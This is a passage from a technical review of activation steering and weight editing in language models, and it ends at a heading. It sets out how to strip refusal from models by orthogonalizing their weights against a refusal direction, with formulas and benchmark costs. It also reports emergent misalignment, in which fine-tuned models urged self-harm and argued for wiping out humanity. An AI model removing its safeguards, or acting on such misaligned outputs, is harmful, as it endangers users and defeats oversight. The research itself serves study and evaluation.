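For example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and let W have the columns (2, 1) and (−4, 3). For the input (1, 0), W outputs (2, 1), whose component along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r̂, or (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6). The weight edit subtracts 2r̂ from the column in advance. For the input (0, 1), W outputs (−4, 3), which is at right angles to r̂, so the edit leaves that column unchanged.

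| Output of W | After ablation | After adding −2r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−4, 3) | (−4, 3) | (−5.2, 1.4) |

Adding a constant −2r̂ has the same effect as ablation on the first output, but it also changes the second, which had no component along r̂ to remove. This is one reason ablation can impair the model less on harmless text.

The edit has to cover everything that writes to the stream, including embeddings and biases. A hook at a single layer is not equivalent to this edit, because later layers can write along r̂ again. The exact match also fails in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, because they rescale each number in a component's output before adding it to the stream, which can restore part of the direction that the edit removed.

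### Other hooks that fit into the weights

A weight edit can replace a hook that multiplies a layer's output by a fixed matrix, adds a constant, or does both, as long as the hook acts on every token. Activation addition only adds a constant, so changing an MLP's bias from b to b + αv has the same effect, as Arditi and colleagues point out.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker et al., 2026) states that a constant addition cannot be absorbed into weights. This is true of the matrices, which return zero for a zero input and so can't supply a constant, but a bias, which is also a stored parameter, can. Llama 3 has no biases in these layers, so developers would have to add one and run the model with software that reads it.

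A bias acts on every token of every prompt, so it can't reproduce a hook that adds the vector only at the last token position, as in Bhandari and Wade's main tests, or only on prompts that a gate selects. Developers who stored such a vector as a bias would be intervening more broadly than they had tested, and would probably reduce the model's capabilities more.

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, store a hook whose push depends on the activation. They train a probe that scores how strongly an activation x expresses a concept:

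f(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + k

where A is a symmetric matrix, w a vector and k a constant. The hook moves x in the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is 2Ax + w:

x′ = x + α(2Ax + w) = (I + 2αA)x + αw

The push varies with x, but the formula is still a fixed matrix times x plus a constant. If a layer with matrix W and bias b produces x, the edited layer has

W′ = (I + 2αA)W

b′ = (I + 2αA)b + αw

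For instance, suppose each token's activation is a single number, and let A = −0.5, w = 3 and α = 0.5. The hook computes x′ = 0.5x + 1.5, which moves every activation halfway towards 3, so 1 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 4. Halving the layer's weight and bias, then adding 1.5 to the bias, has the same effect.

Zhu and Khalili prove that this method cannot extend beyond quadratic scores. If a hook that follows the slope of a smooth score only multiplies x by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, the slope must be a linear function of x plus a constant. The score's second derivatives are then constant, so the score has no terms above the second degree.

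The method also has trouble with the residual stream, where a hook has to transform the earlier contents x as well as the new output Wt. x reaches the next layer without passing through a matrix that could absorb the change. Directional ablation avoids this problem only because editing all the earlier writes makes Px = x.

The quadratic edit, which depends on the input, seems to lower benchmark scores about as much as a constant vector does. When Zhu and Khalili used it to steer Llama 2 7B towards refusing harmful requests, the model's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge were within 0.6 points of those with either of two constant vectors. The results on truthfulness were less clear, because the quadratic edit led to more true answers (41.6%, compared with 38.1% and 39.5% for the constant vectors) but also to higher cross-entropy on held-out text (2.41 nats, compared with 2.13 and 2.17).

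Zhu and Khalili call these losses comparable, though a gap of 0.28 nats means perplexity is about 32% higher. KL divergence from the original model was almost the same for all three methods, which is hard to reconcile with that gap. The quadratic method did not have this disadvantage on Gemma 3 12B.

### Ablation and addition on harmless text

Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with activation addition in 13 chat models released in 2023 and 2024, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For the addition, they subtracted the whole difference-of-means vector for refusal at one layer. The two methods suppressed refusal about equally well. Averaged over the 13 models, cross-entropy rose by these amounts, in nats per token:

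| Text | Ablation | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Web text from The Pile | 0.004 | 0.160 |
| Answers in Alpaca, a set of instructions | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| The original model's own replies | 0.023 | 0.313 |

On the models' own replies to harmless instructions, addition raised the loss about 13 times as much as ablation did, and it raised the loss more in all 13 models. The results on Alpaca's answers were mixed, and addition lowered the loss in three of the Llama models.

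Arditi and colleagues explain the difference with a plot of activations from Gemma 7B. Subtracting the refusal vector moves the activations of harmful prompts to where harmless prompts' activations normally lie. But it also moves the activations of harmless prompts by the same amount, to a region that ordinary prompts don't reach.

The comparison tested only one addition coefficient per model. A smaller coefficient might have suppressed refusal almost as well and would have degraded the model less, so the table may overstate the advantage of ablation. But ablation caused little degradation without any search for a coefficient.

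Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA to stop it from refusing. Ablation, addition and LoRA each brought the refusal rate to 1% or less. Loss on the model's own replies rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation, 0.273 with LoRA and 0.441 with addition. LoRA lowered the loss on Alpaca from 1.912 to 1.626, probably because the training replies resembled Alpaca's answers.

### Benchmark scores of the edited models

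Arditi and colleagues then built the ablation into the weights and ran six benchmarks. Besides the tests described earlier, these included WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. For HellaSwag they used a sample of 400 questions.

| Benchmark | Average change, in points | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) |
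| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) |
| WinoGrande | −0.3 | −1.3 (Yi 34B) |
| HellaSwag sample | 0.0 | −2.5 (Llama 3 8B) |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) |

The average loss was below one point on every test except TruthfulQA. The GSM8K result is the most reassuring because the edit acted on every token as the models wrote out their solutions. Activation addition with Raj's coefficients lowered GSM8K accuracy by about ten points on average, although on other models and mostly for other behaviours.

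Qwen 7B was the clearest exception. Its GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8% and its MMLU score from 56.8% to 54.8%, and both drops were statistically significant. Yi 34B had smaller but significant losses on MMLU and WinoGrande.

The KL divergence check did not catch the problem with Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues rejected any direction whose removal caused a KL of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts, measured at the first token of the reply. The directions they kept had values from 0.014 to 0.092. Qwen 7B's was 0.069, lower than the values for four other models. Llama 2 13B had the highest value, yet its MMLU score did not change and its GSM8K score fell by only 0.3 points.

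### Why TruthfulQA scores fell

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics chat models learn to refuse. Arditi and colleagues therefore suggest that a model without safeguards may answer them differently.

One example is the question of why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. The edited model answered that there was no definitive proof, then gave reasons a government might hide the truth. It still had the relevant knowledge, since it mentioned the lack of proof, but it had become more likely to go along with the question.

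The fall in TruthfulQA scores therefore looks more like a change in behaviour than a loss of knowledge, especially as MMLU and ARC scores barely changed. Other researchers had seen TruthfulQA scores drop after removing refusal by fine-tuning, so the effect probably accompanies weaker refusal and isn't specific to this edit.

Even so, the fall is mainly off-target behaviour in the terms used here. Arditi and colleagues set out to stop the models from declining harmful requests, and correcting a false premise is a different behaviour that most users want. The developers of the less sycophantic chatbot would consider the fall serious, because their model is supposed to correct its users.

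Reporting the scores by topic would test this explanation. If scores fell only on questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, that would point to a change in behaviour, while an equal fall on questions about nutrition or history would suggest more general damage. Asking about the same facts without a misleading premise would help to distinguish lost knowledge from answers that go along with the premise.

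The edit also made the model describe its own behavior incorrectly, a side effect that a benchmark of academic knowledge would not detect. On harmless instructions, the edited Llama 3 8B often gave word for word the same reply as the original. But when the researchers asked which of several requests it would reject, it chose the same ones as before and gave incoherent reasons, even though the edit had almost eliminated its refusals.

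### Results on newer models

Later studies also find small losses on multiple-choice tests. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) orthogonalized the weights of six newer models against the refusal direction and, separately, against a random direction. They scored each model on 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change in points, refusal direction removed | Change in points, random direction removed |
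|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Only Qwen3 32B lost more than 0.2 points when Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction. Its 2.1-point loss could be noise, depending on how many individual answers changed. The models had only four tokens to answer, so the test could not detect damage to longer reasoning.

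*Centered Ablation* (2026) adds some evidence on written solutions, though it ablated only at the last layer. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of 100 GSM8K problems in every condition. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to between 79% and 81%, and Gemma 2 9B from 84% to 83%. With 100 problems, each score has a standard error of three to four points, so these results rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss. They also don't show the effect of ablating at every layer, because the earlier layers ran as usual.

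Directions for behaviours other than refusal have received less testing. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* ablated a direction that leads models to adjust their answers based on hints about who the user is. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B stayed within 0.6 points of their original MMLU scores at every ablation strength. The only larger change was a 2.8-point drop in Qwen3-8B at the highest strength.

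That drop is hard to interpret because prompting Qwen3-8B to ignore demographic information raised its score by ten points. The original score therefore probably understated the model's knowledge, and the drop may have little to do with ability.

Weight edits that remove refusal sometimes cause larger losses, such as the 18.81-point drop on GSM8K in Yi-1.5-9B and the 21.4-point average loss in Young's worst model. Small average losses therefore don't guarantee a small loss in an untested model.

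### When zero is the wrong value

Ablation sets an activation's component along r̂ to zero. This does little harm if ordinary activations are already close to zero along r̂, but they may not be. Suppose the component averages 10 on harmless prompts and 14 on harmful ones. Ablation moves both to 0, so it changes harmless activations by an average of 10, more than the difference of 4 it was meant to remove.

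Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, propose resetting the component to its usual value instead. Their method, affine concept editing, computes

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ

where μ is the average activation on prompts that don't bring out the behaviour. In the example, this moves both groups to 10 and leaves a typical harmless activation where it was. The method can then add a multiple of the steering vector to set the behaviour at a chosen level. This is the ACE method that Siu and colleagues tested in *SteeringSafety*.

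The clearest case for the correction is Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it produce strings of digits and word fragments, but with the correction it wrote readable text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2. They show the difference in a sample reply and report no benchmark scores, so the correction's effect on ability is unknown.

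The corrected version can also be built into the weights. Developers first orthogonalize every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, so that nothing in the model writes along r̂. They then add r̂r̂ᵀμ to every token embedding, which keeps the component along r̂ at its usual value in every layer. If the usual value differs between layers, they can add a bias at each layer to correct for the difference.

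A value far from zero might also partly explain the trouble with Gemma 3. In four Llama and Qwen models, Nguyen and colleagues found refusal directions whose removal caused a KL divergence of only 0.03 to 0.09 on harmless prompts. In three Gemma 3 models, they found no direction whose removal caused a divergence below 0.5. The directions they used there had values of 5.65 in the 4B model, 1.81 in the 12B and 0.74 in the 27B.

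Even so, the MMLU scores of the two larger Gemma models changed by at most 0.2 points. A KL of 1.81 nats means that the edit greatly changed the 12B model's next-token probabilities, which MMLU did not detect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the edit removed much harmless behaviour along with refusal. Repeating the test with the affine correction would show whether the distance from zero was the cause.

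### Removing a random direction

If removing the refusal direction changes some other behaviour, the cause may be that direction or the editing in general. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with ten random directions per model. They measured whether a model could recognise that a prefill attack had supplied words in its reply, by asking it after each reply whether it had meant to say that. The recognition gap is the share of ordinary replies the model said it intended, minus the same share for prefilled replies.

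| Model | Original gap | Refusal direction removed | Random directions removed (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 (6.0 to 15.8) |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 (3.8 to 7.3) |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 (−4.4 to −1.8) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 (1.0 to 6.4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 (14.7 to 19.9) |

In Qwen3 14B, removing any one of the ten random directions closed the gap as much as removing the refusal direction did. Without this control, the result would have suggested that the model's ability to recognise an attack depended on the refusal direction alone. In the other four models, removing the refusal direction had a larger effect than removing any of the random ones.

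The original Qwen3 14B accepted 83.9% of its ordinary replies and 42.1% of the prefilled ones as its own. Removing the refusal direction changed these rates to 74.1% and 73.6%, while removing random directions changed them to an average of 84.8% and 87.6%. Both edits changed MMLU accuracy by less than a percentage point.

Removing a random direction had a surprisingly large effect. Qwen3 14B has 5,120 numbers in its residual stream, so a random direction should on average carry only about 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length. The effect may arise because a few of those numbers are extremely large in many transformers, and removing a random direction spreads a little of each across all the others. Alternatively, saving and reloading the edited model may have changed something else. Saving and reloading an unedited copy would test this.

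A random-direction control for side effects is easy to add because it needs no new examples or training. It would also have helped interpret the three-point drop on TruthfulQA. If random edits had lowered the score by as much, weaker refusal could not be the explanation.

### Partial removal

Developers can also remove part of a direction, or strengthen it. Glass and colleagues use the edits

W′ = W − a r̂r̂ᵀW

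to weaken a behaviour and

W′ = W + a r̂r̂ᵀW

to strengthen it, with a between 0 and 1. Unlike activation addition, the second edit only multiplies what a component already writes along r̂, so it can't introduce a behaviour where there is no trace of it.

A partial weight edit and a partial hook on the residual stream give different results. Suppose two components each write 1 along r̂, and a is 0.5. The weight edit halves each contribution, leaving a total of 1. A hook that halves the stream's value along r̂ after every write leaves 0.5 after the first and (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 after the second, because it halves the first contribution twice. To match the edit, the hook has to act on each component's output before it is added to the stream. Complete removal leaves zero with either method.

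Glass and colleagues edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to refuse less or to give shorter replies. Fully strengthening the brevity direction at every layer made the models produce degenerate text, so they searched for a separate strength for each layer that would shorten replies while keeping KL divergence on harmless prompts low. The average reply fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens.

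They used layer-wise strengths against refusal in Qwen3 14B and SOLAR 10.7B, and complete removal in three Llama models. They say the layer-wise method usually disturbs unrelated prompts less for the same effect. But they report neither KL values nor benchmark scores for the edited models, and they did not try both methods on the same model, so we don't know how much capability the layer-wise method preserves. Searching for low KL also won't necessarily find the edit that loses the least capability, as Young's results showed.

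### Edits that outlast their effect

The main question for Glass and colleagues was whether stored edits survive further training. They trained the edited models either on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) or with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the replies. These are the averages over the five models:

| Measure | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
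|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of reply, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored most of the refusals, although only about 0.1% of the example replies were refusals. The reduction in reply length persisted better, probably because few examples counteracted it, but SOLAR's replies returned to their original length. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used different data, so the results don't establish that reinforcement learning generally undoes less of an edit.

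In every run, training reversed less than 0.8% of the weight edit, even where the behaviour had fully returned. Training changed what the matrices write along the edited direction almost three times as much as what they write along a random direction, but the new pattern was largely unrelated to the one the edit had removed. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models produced the behaviour in other ways after training, but did not trace how.

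An edit can therefore remain in the weights but no longer work, so developers need to test the intended behaviour again after any further training. They should also repeat their capability tests, because the damage from an edit could outlast its benefit. Glass and colleagues did not examine this possibility. They recommend a hook over a stored edit where a hook is practical, because developers can recompute the direction from the retrained model.

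## What fine-tuning and targeted parameter edits cost

Complete directional ablation is one of the few weight edits that exactly match a simple activation hook. Fine-tuning changes the weights based on training data, and fact editing changes them based on one stored fact. The damage from either method depends on how those changes affect activations that the developers may never have examined.

### How a weight change acts on an activation

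A matrix W that receives the activation h outputs Wh. After an edit ΔW, it outputs

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

The edit adds ΔWh, a shift that depends on h, whereas activation addition adds the same αv to every token. The simplest case is a LoRA edit of rank one, where ΔW = baᵀ for two vectors a and b. The shift is then

ΔWh = (a·h)b

The edit computes one number from the activation, a·h, and adds b in proportion to it. Suppose the chatbot's developers train such an edit to reduce sycophancy, with a = (1, 0) and b pointing towards disagreement. They then compare it with a hook that always adds 2b.

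| Prompt | h | Edit adds | Hook adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user fishing for praise | (2, 1) | 2b | 2b |
| A sum | (0, 3) | 0 | 2b |
| A kind of prompt nobody tested | (−6, 1) | −6b | 2b |

Unlike the hook, which pushes on every prompt, the edit doesn't affect the sum. But it pushes the third prompt three times as hard in the opposite direction, so the chatbot may become more sycophantic there. With a fixed vector, developers know the size of the push on every prompt before testing. The effect of a real fine-tuned edit depends on many numbers in many layers, so it is more selective but harder to predict on new prompts.

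### Reproducing a fine-tuned edit with a hook

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when a hook can imitate fine-tuning. They analysed the type of MLP used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which computes

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here W_g, W_u and W_d are weight matrices, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. For small changes, a first-order approximation keeps the terms proportional to the change and drops its squares and products. If a hook adds Δh to the MLP's input, the output changes by about

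W_d[p ⊙ (W_g Δh) + q ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

where p and q depend only on the original activation. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by about

W_d[p ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + q ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

The bracketed parts have the same form, although one Δh can't always match both terms at once. A hook placed before the MLP has no term corresponding to the last part, ΔW_d m, but a hook placed after the MLP can add that shift directly.

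Such a hook would still miss what fine-tuning changes in the attention components. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output made up only 40% to 70% of the size of a layer's full output. Adila and colleagues therefore put their hook on the residual stream after each whole layer and trained it to compute

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ reads a few numbers from the stream and W₂ writes a shift based on them. In their main comparison they left out φ, which makes the shift W₂W₁h, a product of two thin matrices like LoRA's BA. This is a hook in the sense used here, but it is far more flexible than a steering vector.

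They compared it with full fine-tuning on six tasks covering common sense, mathematics and long inputs. They also trained a version with one fixed vector per layer. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Input-dependent hook | Fixed vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.7 | −4.7 | −1.7 |
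| Qwen3 4B | −0.9 | −3.4 | +0.8 |

Across the three models tested, the input-dependent hook came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. Making the shift depend on the input added 2.4 to 4.0 points over fixed vectors. LoRA did better than the hook on Qwen3 4B, with about ten times as many trained parameters, although the abstract describes the method as consistently better than LoRA.

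All these scores are for the tasks the models were trained on, so they measure the intended effect. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study broader side effects comprehensively, and that their equivalence may fail when the changes are large. A hook that copied a fine-tuned model's activations on every prompt would also copy the damage from fine-tuning, while one that copied them only on the training task could do either more or less damage on other tasks than fine-tuning does.

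Fine-tuning an MLP's output matrix changes only what the MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas a hook after the layer transforms that addition together with the stream's earlier contents. Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and a hook jointly, forcing them to write in perpendicular directions, and report gains of up to 3.8 points over either method alone.

### Turning a fine-tuned edit into a steering vector

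Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, translated in the other direction. They multiplied a LoRA edit by a strength s and measured how fast the activations h at a chosen layer begin to move as s rises from zero. Averaging that rate over many prompts gives a steering vector:

v = average over prompts of ∂h/∂s, at s = 0

Averaging removes the edit's dependence on the input. In the earlier example, the rate is (a·h)b, which is 2b, 0 and −6b for the three prompts. The average, −1.33b, would make the model's response to the user fishing for praise more sycophantic. Averaging over similar prompts avoids this, but the resulting vector still applies the same change to a sum as to a plea for praise. The approximation itself adds a second error, which grows roughly with the square of s.

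Kunda and colleagues trained LoRA edits for three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) in three models, then steered at a single layer. A classifier judged whether replies showed the requested styles, alone and in combination. Adherence averaged 46.4%, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method and 27.4% for difference-of-means vectors.

Most of the lead came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where adherence was 64.7% against 25.4% for the best alternative. On Gemma-4-E2B, the figures were 32.0% and 31.3%. The combined LoRA edits reached 79.9% when applied to the weights in every layer. Converting them into a steering vector therefore lost much of their effect, although steering at only one layer explains part of the gap. The main results measure only adherence, so they don't show whether a vector derived from fine-tuning reduces capability less than an ordinary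 one.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during further training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured it in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitated correct replies written by Llama 3.3 70B, and in reinforcement learning, where it wrote its own replies and received a reward for correct ones. They trained models on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle where the model must write an equation using given numbers, and then tested them on the other two tasks as well as MATH and two safety datasets.

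| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
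| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement. The losses average safety tests with tests of ability, so they mix lost capability with off-target behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning caused much larger losses in every row, including the three where the model also learned less. On AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after supervised training on Countdown, which suggests that its replies no longer worked as conversation at all.

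Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the source of the training replies. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version during reinforcement learning had little effect in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct replies still caused severe forgetting if they all came from the original model. But when the model wrote new replies at the start of each pass through the data, it learned about as much as with ordinary supervised training and forgot little or nothing. The chatbot's developers could do the same by having the model draft polite disagreements, keeping the good ones, and repeating this throughout training.

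### KL divergence as a predictor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposed that KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), measured on prompts from the new task, explains forgetting regardless of the training method. Many models can solve a new task equally well. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because it can only reinforce replies the model already produces, while supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever replies are in the data.

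In a test that needed little compute, researchers trained a three-layer network to recognise pictures of clothes and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so there were many correct solutions at different distances from the original network.

| Measure of change | R² for predicting forgetting |
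|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) | 0.93 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

They also worked out which correct labels would minimize the divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of solution matters more than the algorithm. The weak results for activations and weights are a reason for caution about steering too, since relative strength measures how far activations move. In the language-model experiments, which trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, the R² for KL was 0.71.

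Later tests by Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 (R² = 0.27) across all their models, methods and tasks. Pooling the tasks may partly explain this. In Llama 3.2 1B, supervised training on Countdown produced a divergence of 1,255 and a loss of 24.2 points, while training on MMLU produced a divergence of only 48 but a larger loss of 28.9 points. Divergences as high as 1,255 suggest that they summed the divergence over all the tokens of a reply, which makes long replies look more damaged.

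Even among runs on the same task, divergence only partly predicts forgetting. For the two small models whose figures Chen and colleagues list, reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in all six cases. But of the two supervised methods, the one with higher divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six models per comparison. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL tracked forgetting when random changes to the weights guided the training, but not under reinforcement learning. KL can therefore distinguish mild training from damaging training, as it does for steering,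 but it is unreliable for choosing between similar runs.

### When a good local approximation fails

Experiments on forgetting also test the first-order reasoning used to translate between weights and activations. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) made small changes to a model's parameters and recorded how its answers to 64 protected facts shifted. For each fact, they tracked a margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. The model has forgotten a fact when its margin falls below zero.

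Their approximation predicted the effects of small new parameter changes almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in the main tests. But five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the approximation on.

Su and Zhang had more success with the modest goal of setting an upper limit on the chance that a training run would erase a given fact. Let a be the distance from the fact's margin to a boundary just above zero, and let R measure how much the approximation shifts during training. A limit calculated without R failed in 14 of 112 test conditions, always on facts whose R was at least as large as a. The full version applies only when R is smaller than a, and it held in every condition. The equivalence found by Adila and colleagues could have the same problem, since a formula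 that holds for small changes may not hold for changes large enough to do damage.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A widely cited 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but forgets less. Later results are mixed. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about equal forgetting with the two methods. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 on clinical guidelines and tested it on other tasks. Full fine-tuning lost 1.9 or 4.7 points on average, depending on the training data. LoRA did worse, losing 11.1 and 14.1 points on instruction following.

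Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods using the learning rate that produced the most learning for each. Suppose that, at those rates, full fine-tuning gains 25 points on the new task and loses 8 elsewhere, while LoRA gains 20 and loses 3. LoRA loses less, but full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might also gain 20 and lose only 2, which would make it the better choice for the same gain.

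Liu and colleagues tried many learning rates and found that for every LoRA model they trained from GPT-2, some fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They found the same with Llama 2 7B on mathematics. Full fine-tuning had this advantage when it used the same optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as the original training. When they compared each method at its best learning rate, they reproduced the 2024 finding.

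*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also supports the importance of the learning rate, and recommends the smallest one that doesn't reduce performance on the new task. Lowering the learning rate is like lowering a steering coefficient, in that it can reduce side effects but also weaken the intended effect. Chen and colleagues found that a small learning rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same performance on the new task as a larger one.

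LoRA still compares well with other methods that train few parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six such methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. It caused the most in one of the other settings, which used a Qwen model and an unusually high learning rate.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. They named this emergent misalignment. Later studies have produced it by training on bad advice or even harmless-looking data, and through reinforcement learning.

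The published misalignment rates are hard to compare. In most studies, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the tested model answers between a handful and about fifty questions, and a language model grades each reply from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Suppose a model gives 80 coherent replies, of which 12 score below 30 for alignment and another 8 score between 30 and 50. Its misalignment rate is 15%, but raising the alignment threshold to 50 would increase the rate to 25%.

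Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to measure the change more carefully. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with the original. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with well-behaved replies.

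The evaluation excluded test items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice hasn't generalised if it only gives more bad medical advice. It also measured capability, coherence and refusal separately. The controls showed almost no rise in misalignment, so fine-tuning on those prompts was not enough to cause it. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often differed widely in which of the eight behaviours had changed.

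EMERGE is a step towards a matrix of side effects for fine-tuning like the one that exists for steering. It covers 13 training sets but only eight behaviours, most of them harmful, compared with the 67 that Ong and colleagues measured. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per dataset, so the results don't show how much chance affected each run.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model more broadly misaligned. Some think training strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model, which corresponds to a few directions in activation space. Others attribute the misalignment to the intent implied by the data, since a person who slips security holes into code probably means harm. Still others attribute it to the training process. The evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so nobody has properly tested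 them against one another.

A rank-one LoRA edit illustrates the first explanation. Domingues and colleagues note that a single such edit can cause emergent misalignment. The edit adds (a·h)b to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input, so it acts like a steering vector b whose strength depends on the prompt. If training on insecure code finds a b that produces malice in general, and a·h is also large for ordinary questions, the chatbot becomes malicious on those questions too.

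Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The original model's activations on the test prompts also helped predict which of those prompts would elicit misaligned answers after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes persona explanations for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of the model's internals. It considers whether the original model already represents the narrow and broad cases as similar, which would make the spread of misalignment between them less surprising.

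Reading the training data doesn't always reveal the danger. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. Developers who fine-tune a chatbot against sycophancy therefore need to test the finished model's behaviour, even if the training examples look harmless.

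### Changing a stored fact

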